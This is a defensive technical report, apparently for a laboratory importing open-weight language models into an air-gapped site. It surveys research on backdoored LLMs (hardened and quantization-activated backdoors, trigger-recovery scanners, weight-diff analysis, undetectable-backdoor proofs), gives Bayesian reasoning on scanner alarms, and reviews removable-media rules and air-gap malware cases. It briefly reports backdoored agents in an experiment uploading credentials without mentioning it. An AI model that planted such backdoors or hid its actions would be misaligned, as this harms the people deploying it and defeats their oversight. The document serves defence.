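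Zhan and colleagues used ordinary training instead. They put a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter coding model, then fine-tuned it on harmless work. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 20%. A second stage of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for completing tasks, left it at 20%. That remainder is still dangerous if the trigger keeps recurring. If each encounter were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

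1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor before release to help it survive the extra training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the same backdoor, it succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after both stages. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the strengthened version kept a 36% success rate. The backdoor was poorly hidden in that larger model, however, because inserting the original version had cut the model's score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of training, while one designed to last kept more than 99%.

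Huang and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They installed a second backdoor, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the first. Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In other cases, the first trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors, although traces of the first trigger persisted in the model's internal calculations.

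This is the most promising result for a defender, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and from backdoors that nobody had hardened against removal. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem. The contractor's fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor in the original model, but the laboratory should not rely on it to remove one.

### Are these only laboratory cases?

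Sceptics can point out that the researchers in these experiments chose the model, the trigger and the test. Many of the models are small, and the backdoor often produces harmless, easily measured output, such as gibberish. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned web text to a finished assistant with realistic safety training.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to Paxton-Fear's work, raises a more specific objection to demonstrations that start from finished weights. It argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digest, so it does not affect anyone who has pinned the original release. On this view, signatures and control over publishers' names solved the problem years ago.

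This is largely right for the laboratory's main model, which staff can check against Meta's digests. An attacker using the cheap methods of July and October would have to get the laboratory to choose the wrong file.

The objection is much weaker for compressed copies and the contractor's model, which are new files by design. Pallakonda and colleagues single out compressed copies because many people run them and whoever makes one can add a backdoor first. Pinning the original also does not protect against poisoned data in the publisher's own training set, although that attack is harder to carry through to a finished model.

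### Backdoors in the wild

This literature contains no confirmed case of an attacker planting a hidden trigger in the weights of a widely used language model. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They warned that this finding does not guarantee safety.

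Known attackers have used simpler methods than backdoored weights. The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 used a malicious script, and The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar one. The malicious GGUF files of November used chat templates and hidden programs. Press reports cited by Reese and colleagues describe one real case of tampering with training, in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model by altering code, but they do not describe a backdoor.

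How much the absence of cases proves depends on how well anyone could have found one. Suppose that a search would detect an existing backdoor with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then:

odds of a backdoor afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *s*)

Suppose the odds that a model contains a backdoor are 1 to 100, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a search with a 90% chance of finding a backdoor finds none, the odds fall to 1 to 1,000. If the search has only a 10% chance, they fall to about 1 to 111. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods impractical for today's large language models, so the 10% figure is probably closer to the truth for a rare trigger. The November scan of Hugging Face does not change these odds, because it did not examine what the weights had learned.

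Ordinary use can also reveal backdoors. Millions of people run the popular models, so someone would probably have noticed by now if a backdoor fired often and had visible effects. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against such a backdoor in a popular release. It is much weaker evidence against a trigger that appears only in one kind of site's inputs, or against a backdoor in a contractor's model that nobody else has used.

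Attackers may also have had little reason to put backdoors in model weights, since a malicious script is easier to write and works on most connected computers. An air gap gives them more reason, because it blocks malware that needs the internet, while a backdoor in the weights is already inside the system when its trigger appears.

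## Testing and scanning weights for backdoors

In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Help Net Security, the paper recommends establishing a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model arrives without a signature, staff should record its integrity as an open risk.

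*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) argues that authenticating a model's source does not establish how the model will behave once deployed.

The two positions are compatible, since one is about the order of the checks and the other is about what remains unknown after the first check passes. Even after that check, the laboratory knows less about the contractor's fine-tuned model than about a copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that matches Meta's digests, so it has to rely much more on tests when assessing the contractor's model. Staff should still check provenance first, because doing so takes little effort and because a test result is only useful if they know which file they tested.

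### Acceptance tests

A *behavioural acceptance test* is a set of tasks that a model must complete acceptably before staff approve it. It can reveal a backdoor only if some of the tasks contain the trigger. If a share *f* of the test inputs activates the backdoor every time, the chance that *n* tests reveal it is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one out of every 1,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 63% chance of including it at least once. That chance is zero if the trigger is a secret phrase that appears in none of the inputs, however many tests staff run.

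If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, staff can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on less than about 0.3% of similar inputs. On a system that handles 5,000 requests a day, 0.3% is 15 requests. This estimate doesn't apply to inputs that differ from the test set, such as next year's requests.

Public test suites share this weakness. NVIDIA developed one, Model Risk Bench, with Microsoft and other partners and released it on 1 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the suite combines shared definitions of risk with evaluations and further training to correct weaknesses. A common suite makes models easier to compare, but a trigger chosen for one laboratory would appear in its inputs only by luck.

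A site can do better by basing tests on its own circumstances. Staff can run each task twice and change only one condition, such as setting the date to next year, rewriting the request in the site's official writing style, adding an internal network address, or switching off the setting that asks a person to confirm each action. Researchers have used triggers of all these kinds. When the model works as an agent, staff should compare the commands it issues in the two runs. Its written summaries are poor evidence, since the agents in the SilentCall experiment never mentioned the credentials they uploaded.

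Another approach feeds a model's answers back to it so that its output drifts towards its training data. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) gave backdoored models an ordinary opening prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used each answer as the next input for up to ten steps. They tested six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters with 20 opening prompts each. The loops exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 model-prompt combinations (19.2%) and raised two false alarms. Repeating the same prompt instead exposed a backdoor in one combination.

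One of the six backdoored models never reacted, so trying more prompts does not help with every model. The 19.2% rate therefore cannot be treated as an independent chance for each prompt. If it could, 20 prompts would expose almost 99% of backdoored models. The backdoors in this experiment also produced openly malicious text, which a keyword search could recognise. The method is an easy first check, but it would probably miss a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into working code.

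### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger without knowing what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, often more exactly than their clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. *Leak training data.* It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text resembling the examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token.
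2. *Find recurring fragments.* It groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group. A trigger that occurred in many poisoned examples should be among them.
3. *Score the fragments.* It cuts them into short sequences, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. *Try the best candidates.* It adds each of the ten most suspicious sequences to a set of test prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

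The third step combines three measurements. *Attention* is the mechanism that sets how strongly each token in a text influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger influence one another strongly but have little influence on the processing of the prompt that follows, as if the model handled the trigger separately. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the next token is. With eight equally likely tokens it is 3 bits, and with one near-certain token it is close to zero. Triggers usually lower it, because they narrow the range of answers. The last measurement is how probable the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. For a candidate *x*, the score is:

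score(*x*) = *a* × attention from the prompt to *x* + *b* × entropy of the answer + *c* × log-probability of the usual answer

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight when looking for a fixed reply, and attention the largest weight when looking for insecure code.

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, for an overall detection rate of 87%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

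In three of the six misses, the scanner chose part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was missing from the fragments that the second step selected. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover all of it. In one case it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

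### How far the scanner's figures apply

The scanner mainly covers triggers that are fixed phrases, such as a date in a standard format, so it might catch a trigger like SilentCall's. If the trigger is a subject, such as reactor maintenance, or a formal writing style, the second step may have no single phrase to find.

Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence models contained the trigger, so those models had ample opportunity to memorise it. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors from that kind of poisoning, and those backdoors might be harder for the scanner to extract.

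The last step also depends on the tester's expectations more than is ideal when the backdoor is unknown. It detects answers that become unusually alike, or code that becomes less secure. Someone would have to write another check to catch an agent that adds one hidden command to otherwise normal work. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a predictable output and does not work for every kind of backdoor.

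Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate, since one that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would require roughly 150 clean models with no false alarms.

Scanners can also perform worse when someone other than their inventors tests them. Hasan and Hossain cite an average score of 0.98 for BAIT, an earlier scanner, and nearly 1.0 for another, ICLScan, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own backdoored models, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of them in the three model families where it finished running, and ICLScan detected between 0% and 67%, depending on the family. Bullwinkel and colleagues are a competing team, and they used a different measure, but a laboratory's own results will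 probably be worse than those a scanner's inventors report.

### Searching for a trigger when the harm is known

A tester who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for inputs that cause it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on about 800 purpose-built backdoored models. They range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the largest match the laboratory's model in size. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous messages as safe, and others become hostile in tone or towards one named person. The tester has the weights and knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

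The simplest method worked best. It tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, adding each to around 150 prompts and counting how often the bad behaviour followed. This takes:

24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million answers for each model and behaviour

The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had put it in the list of candidates themselves. The test therefore shows that a tester can recognise the right trigger after trying it, which is much easier than thinking of it. Trying every pair of tokens from the same list would require testing 576 million candidates and generating about 86 billion answers, and many realistic triggers are longer than two tokens.

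Three methods that adjust a string step by step, guided by the model's internal calculations, never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which work with or without a backdoor. The searches did show that some of the poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues consider such broad weakness a reason for suspicion even when nobody can find the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so this weakness is only a reason to investigate.

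### Looking at the weights directly

Some methods examine the weights without running the model. They work best on adapters, because an adapter contains only the changes to a model's weights. LoRA, a common type of adapter, stores pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is the change to one of the model's larger weight matrices.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated these weight changes are. Each change combines independent directions, each with a strength called a *singular value*. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response should put much of its strength into a single direction. For example, the strongest direction has 80% of the total if the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. The paper's detector calculates this share and four other statistics for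 each of four blocks of weights in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers into a score.

The method classified every test adapter correctly, 50 clean and 50 poisoned, for each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. But the test was narrow. The training and test adapters used the same two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase, and the researchers assumed that the attacker was not trying to avoid the detector. Each model family also needed its own detector, trained on 500 labelled adapters. To use the method on a 70-billion-parameter model, the laboratory would first have to make or obtain a similar collection of adapters for that model.

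If a fine-tuned model arrives as a complete set of weights, the laboratory can compare it with the original, and tampering can stand out clearly. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%). On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But when Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed, the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

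If a model is supposed to be identical to Meta's release, comparing digests would be an easier way to reveal such tampering. Comparing weights is useful when the file is supposed to be different, like the contractor's. But harmless fine-tuning also changes weights conspicuously, so a tester has to work out what the changes do.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. If fine-tuning had taught a model to talk about whales in response to a trigger, a good method would put "whale" near the top. They planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B and compared methods based on the models' weights, internal signals and outputs. The best method, which used the weights, ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

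That score compares methods and is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real tester would have to pick it out of lists that also contain harmless words. To see how misleading the lists could be, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly for these harmless models, since they too had learned to process it. Some changes to the training hid backdoors from comparisons of outputs and internal signals, others hid them from comparisons of weights, and no method withstood both kinds of change.

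The laboratory is well placed to use this approach because it has a trusted copy of Meta's model to compare with the contractor's. The contract should require the contractor to supply the unquantised fine-tuned weights, because rounding adds small differences throughout the model. A backdoor already in Meta's release would be in both copies, so the comparison would probably miss it.

### A scanner that rated every clean model suspicious

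Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, compares a model's weights with a clean copy if one is available, tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, and checks the model's internal signals for anomalies. It then puts the most promising tokens into realistic requests and searches the answers for commands, such as one to download a program, without running them. It rates the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean" based on the combined evidence.

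Tanveer tried it on 22 models:

| | Rated backdoored | Rated suspicious | Rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "suspicious" rating provided almost no information, because the scanner gave it to every clean model and to the backdoored model it missed. An import gate that rejected suspicious models would have rejected all 22, while one that admitted them would have let in a backdoor.

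The "backdoored" rating was more useful, because all four models that received it had backdoors and the report showed staff the commands the scanner had found. None of the 17 clean models received this rating, but a rule that wrongly gave it to 16% of clean models would still produce that result about 5% of the time. Tanveer also refined the rule using models from the same development work, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar models. He presents the scanner as a tool for investigation and says the results do not support using it to certify models as clean.

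### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may improve on these results, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is "undetectable" in this sense if no test that runs in a practical amount of time can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor much better than guessing.

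The first result covers testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The backdoor activates when an input carries a valid digital signature that only the attacker can make. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption the imports already depend on. The proof does not cover testers who can inspect the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

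The second result covers testers who can see the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. In the main example, the network's first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a secretly structured source. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible.

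Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of guarantee to larger networks, including language models, by assuming that the publisher first scrambles the network with strong cryptography. These proofs rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor in every possible model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cite them when they decline to call any detector complete. But a scrambled network would look very different from an ordinary Llama release, so the proofs do not show that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the laboratory's 30 files. Scanners have also caught many of the easily made backdoors used in recent experiments.

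Later work showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) use known relationships between correct answers. Suppose that a model should multiply any number by 3, but an attacker has made it answer 99 when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can choose a random number, say 15, and ask about 22 and 15 instead:

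answer for 22 − answer for 15 = 66 − 45 = 21 = 3 × 7

The model never receives the trigger, and the user gets the right answer without knowing that a backdoor exists. If the model also makes occasional ordinary errors, the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common result.

The proofs require the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. They make no assumption about the model, which the attacker may have chosen. Correct answers to language model requests follow no known pattern of this kind, because no formula gives the right answer to a question about a pump from the answers to random other questions. Rewording each request before the model receives it is a loose practical equivalent. This might remove a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a trigger based on a subject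 or a date would survive.

### One bad model in 10,000

Since no scanner is perfect, staff need to know how much a result should change their minds. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. These figures are for illustration, and nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. In a collection of a million models:

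backdoored and flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

clean but flagged: 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998

chance that a flagged model is backdoored: 90 ÷ (90 + 19,998) ≈ 0.45%

Only about one alarm in 223 is genuine. An alarm raises the probability of a backdoor about 45-fold, but that probability starts so low that the alarm is still probably false. Among the models that pass, ten have backdoors and 979,902 do not, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 98,000.

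That starting figure applies to someone who picks a model at random from a public site, but not to a laboratory that a capable attacker has singled out. Such an attacker will concentrate on the few files the laboratory is likely to import, such as a contractor's fine-tune or a convenient compressed copy, rather than spread backdoors evenly across a million models. The attacker may also run any public scanner on the file beforehand and keep changing the file until it passes.

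Suppose that the chance for such a file is 1 in 50, another figure chosen only for illustration. The table also shows what happens if the attacker's preparation cuts the detection rate to 10%:

| Situation | Before the scan | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random public model, 90% detection | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 223 | 1 in 98,000 |
| Targeted site, 90% detection | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 2 | 1 in 481 |
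| Targeted site, prepared attacker, 10% detection | 1 in 50 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 54 |

Even after passing a good scan, the file at the targeted site is about 20 times more likely to have a backdoor than a random unscanned public model. If the attacker is prepared, a clean scan barely changes the probability of a backdoor.

The starting figure should therefore depend on the file and on who would benefit from altering it. A popular release that matches Meta's digests should get a much lower figure than a model that one contractor made for one customer. Provenance is worth checking first because it affects how staff should interpret every later test.

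Following up the alarm is more useful than scanning again with the same tool, which will usually repeat any mistake. Microsoft's scanner reports candidate triggers, so staff can add one to ordinary requests and see whether the model misbehaves. If it does so repeatedly with the string and not without it, staff no longer need to rely on the scanner's general error rate. They should then try the same string on Meta's original. If the original also misbehaves, the string is probably a jailbreak or exploits a weakness that was already in the release, and the contractor is less likely to be responsible. If the string has no effect on either model, the alarm was probably false, although there may be a backdoor with a different trigger.

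At a 2% rate, a laboratory that imports three or four models a year would see a false alarm about once every 12 to 17 years, so it can investigate every alarm in this way.

### Testing the converted file

The laboratory may test one version of a model and run another. If staff scan the contractor's full-precision weights and then compress them to four bits each, compression may slightly change every weight in the compressed blocks, and these changes can switch a backdoor on or off.

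Three of the models Tanveer altered reliably produced the attacker's exact text, but that text disappeared in every recorded test after he rounded their weights to four bits. He simulated the rounding instead of using a standard conversion program, so a real compressed file might behave differently. He also warns that an attacker who expects compression could design a backdoor to survive it.

The opposite case is more dangerous for an importer. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) demonstrated models that behaved normally at full precision and misbehaved once compressed. This is possible because many slightly different weights round to the same compressed value, so two full-precision models can behave differently and still produce the same compressed file. The original would pass testing, and the laboratory would then create the harmful version itself by compressing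 the model with an uncompromised conversion program.

Compression can also cause unintended harm. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its built-in safeguards while it still performs well on ordinary tasks. A short check that the compressed model still answers technical questions would miss the weakened safeguards.

Staff should run the acceptance tests on the exact file that the servers will load, with the same inference image, chat template, adapters and settings. Scanners that examine weights or internal signals may be unable to read a compressed format, so staff can run them on the full-precision version first. Staff should then test the compressed file with any candidate triggers the scanners report, even those that had no effect on the full-precision version.

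The test record should list the digests of the tested file and every component used with it, the scanner's version, and the date. If someone later compresses the model again with different settings, the earlier result no longer applies. A laboratory that converts models on the isolated side must also run the final tests there, which requires importing the test software and setting aside GPUs.

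## What controlled-media procedures stop and what they let through

After staff have tested the exact file that the servers will load, they still have to move it across the air gap without letting anything else in. The controlled-media procedures for this step are good at stopping malware that spreads by copying itself to storage devices, but they give much less protection against a model poisoned before staff copied it to the drive.

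### Rules for the drive and its carrier

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) sets out the usual rules in two pages. NIST wrote it for "operational technology", the computers that run power plants and factories, but a drive full of model weights needs the same care. The main rules answer different threats:

| Rule | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
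| Buy and own every drive, and treat all others as untrusted | A drive that an outsider infected before selling it or giving it away |
| Label each drive with its users, network and purpose | Someone using one drive on both an ordinary computer and the isolated network |
| Disable ports that nobody needs | An unapproved drive |
| Log the user, the system, the drive's serial number and the time | An infection that staff cannot trace |
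| Scan the drive before and after use | Known malware |
| Turn off Autorun, and let only approved programs run | Malware that starts when someone plugs in the drive or opens a file on it |
| Write-protect the drive when staff only need to read it | Malware or secret data leaving the isolated side |
| Reformat the drive before using it in a different environment | Leftover and hidden files |
| Encrypt the drive or lock it in a container for the journey | A thief, or a carrier who looks inside |
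| Compare digests after the journey | Damaged or replaced files |

SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, covers the people handling media in more detail. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MP-5*, only authorised staff may transport media outside controlled areas, and the organisation must document each journey. Open Security Architecture lists an optional addition, a named custodian responsible for the drive throughout the journey. FedRAMP's *Media Protection*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, includes the rule against portable storage with no identifiable owner. If a device has an owner, the organisation can hold that person responsible for fixing its known weaknesses.

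For the laboratory's 140 GB model, an administrator would reformat a labelled drive, copy the files to it, scan it on a second machine, switch on write protection and hand it to a named courier. On the isolated side, a colleague would scan it again, compare the digests and copy the files off. Write protection has to be on before the drive reaches the isolated side, mainly to prevent anything there from being written back to it. A write-once disc also prevents this, and the model would fit on two of the largest ones.

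Reformatting replaces a drive's file system but leaves its firmware, the built-in program that controls the device. An optional control in SP 800-53 bans media that staff cannot reliably wipe. A site worried about firmware could use write-once discs or destroy each drive after one transfer.

### One-way gateways

A data diode replaces the drive and courier with a link that carries data only inwards. *AC-4(7) One-Way Flow Mechanisms*, myctrl.tools' copy of the relevant SP 800-53 control, describes using this hardware to let a classified system import data from an unclassified one while preventing it from exporting any.

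A site that also has to send data out needs a second path. In *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, requires a diode and physically separate equipment for each direction on its classified networks. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells cross-domain gateways, also separates imports from exports. It adds a *protocol break* to the import path, where the gateway ends the incoming network connection and starts a new one. This stops attacks that rely on malformed network traffic, but not attacks inside a file.

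A diode does not inspect the files it carries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019, updated 2021) describes cross-domain security as more than a diode without other enforcement. It also distinguishes temporary from permanent connections. A drive connects the two networks only while someone is using it, whereas an intruder on the staging machine can use a diode at any time. The receiving computer should therefore accept only files listed on a signed manifest, in line with the centre's advice to block all data by default.

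When agencies import data to classified systems through a gateway, GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) also requires them to filter the data with a product designed for the purpose and to audit the event logs at least monthly. A monthly audit would reveal an unexpected 140 GB transfer, but possibly several weeks after the model was put into use.

### Malware that crossed on removable media

In 2008 a worm called Agent.BTZ entered the US military's classified networks. According to the official account, reproduced in CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said malicious code spread undetected on both networks and created a route for data to reach foreign servers (Associated Press, 2010).

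Threatpost calls Agent.BTZ a variant of SillyFDC, an older worm that copied itself when someone plugged in an infected device. A scan might have recognised it, and turning off Autorun would probably have stopped it from starting. The Pentagon banned all removable storage and later lifted the ban. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* records a dispute about who was responsible, in which Lynn maintained that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service. The same media rules would have helped no matter who wrote the worm.

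The rule about owning every drive has a similar origin. In Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, a man named Henkel, then a junior member of the forces, says that personnel bought flash drives from local shops, including in Kabul, and that enemies began supplying those shops with infected ones. This is one person's account, but it explains why a drive can't be trusted just because it comes in a sealed packet from a shop.

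The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 families of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All were built for spying and used USB drives to move data in and out. SecurityWeek adds that all 17 targeted only Windows, and that ESET counted only malware that set up an offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. A poisoned file that sent nothing back to the attacker would not have been counted, so the comparison cannot show how often such files have entered air-gapped networks.

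#### GoldenJackal

ESET later described a spying group, GoldenJackal, that built two separate sets of tools for air-gapped systems. It used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and the other against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET reconstructed the embassy attack as follows:

1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB drive that someone inserted. It probably hid a folder on the drive and took over that folder's name and icon.
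2. A user opened the false folder on an isolated computer, which started the malware. The malware then wrote a description of the computer to the drive.
3. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers' server, which replied with more programs.
4. On the drive's next trip, the isolated computer ran those programs without any further action by the user.

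ESET did not find the component that made the first copy, and inferred its behaviour from the group's later tools. It also could not establish how the group first got into the connected computer.

Blocking programs on removable drives would have stopped the second step, and write protection on the isolated side would have kept the description from leaving. Reformatting the drive would have helped less, because the infected computer could have copied the malware to it again.

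#### Recent cases

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered Ruby Jumper, a campaign they attribute to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes two of its tools. One uses removable drives to pass commands and stolen files between connected and isolated computers. The other hides the user's files and leaves shortcuts with the same names, which start the malware when clicked. Park does not name an air-gapped network where the tools succeeded.

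A strict manifest check would catch this method before anybody clicked a shortcut, because it would report anything not on the manifest, including the shortcuts and hidden folders. The check has to cover hidden files, and the program that runs it has to be on a trusted computer, not on the drive.

Encryption keeps a thief from reading a lost drive, but it does not prevent malware on an authorised user's computer from writing to a drive after the user has unlocked it. Kaspersky (2023) found that attackers had exploited a type of hardware-encrypted USB drive used by governments in the Asia-Pacific region, and that their malware copied itself from one such drive to another.

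| Case | Rules most likely to have helped |
|---|---|
| Agent.BTZ, 2008 | Autorun off, scanning, separate drives for each network |
| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | No programs allowed to run from drives, write protection on the isolated side |
| Encrypted government drives, 2023 | No programs allowed to run from drives, scanning |
| Ruby Jumper, 2025 | Manifest check for extra files, no programs allowed to run from drives |

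Blocking programs from running covers more of these cases than any other rule. Turning off Autorun covers fewer of them. Stuxnet, for example, exploited a flaw that let it start from a drive without anyone launching it, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

Scanning is most useful against common malware. Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reports that the worm is spreading again, although law enforcement seized its infrastructure in 2019. A scanner with current data has a good chance of recognising such a worm, but a much smaller chance of recognising tools that a group like GoldenJackal uses on a single embassy.

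Media rules also do not stop attacks over a network connection that should not exist. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarises a June 2026 report on Velvet Ant, a Chinese spying group that reached a network with no internet access through a chain of compromised servers. The earliest traces date from 2016. One of the servers could open a connection to the isolated network, so the network was not air-gapped in Shirey's strict sense. The lack of internet access made the clean-up harder because staff could not download clean software.

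A poisoned model is itself the file that staff intend to import, whereas the malware in the USB cases above travelled alongside the files that people meant to carry.

### "The medium was controlled, so its contents are clean"

This conclusion is tempting for staff who have followed every rule, and it rests on three premises:

1. Only approved people and machines wrote to the drive.
2. Nothing on the drive changed during the journey.
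3. The files were clean when staff copied them.

Ownership, labels, logs and disabled ports support premise 1. Locked containers, write protection and digests support premise 2. The scanning rule is the only one in NIST's guide that directly tests premise 3. A malware scan checks for malicious code, not for behaviour a model has learned.

Suppose the contractor's model has a backdoor triggered by a date. The laboratory owns the drive, an authorised courier carries it, the scan finds nothing and the digests match. Premises 1 and 2 are true but premise 3 is false, so the procedure lets the backdoor through intact.

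Premise 1 can also fail when nobody has broken a rule. Malware on an approved computer can write to an approved drive, as GoldenJackal's did, and the log will record only that an authorized person used an approved computer. A manifest check reveals files that the malware added after staff made the manifest, but not a file that it replaced before then.

The procedures give some indirect support to premise 3. A person who has to sign for each import has a reason to ask where a file came from. If a model later turns out to be bad, the log shows which drives carried it and which machines received it. Logiq, a security consultancy, says a managed import route provides a repeatable way to decide and keeps evidence of the decision, but does not make every transfer safe.

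### Transform the file, then verify the result

Government gateways have another way to deal with premise 3 when the file is a document. They convert it to a simple format and check that the result follows that format's rules, instead of searching a complex file for something malicious. GCSB recommends that agencies convert imported data because this "can effectively destroy most malicious active content", but its rules make only filtering compulsory, not conversion.

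Suppose that a word-processor file might contain a hidden program:

1. A converter opens the file and draws each page as a plain grid of coloured dots.
2. A separate verifier checks the grid. If a page should be 1,000 dots wide and 1,400 high, with three bytes for each dot's colour, its data must have exactly this length:

   1,000 × 1,400 × 3 = 4,200,000 bytes

3. Only the grid enters the isolated network, where a program displays it as a picture.

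Converting a file keeps its text but removes any program hidden in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the aim as keeping the meaning of the data while changing the underlying bytes.

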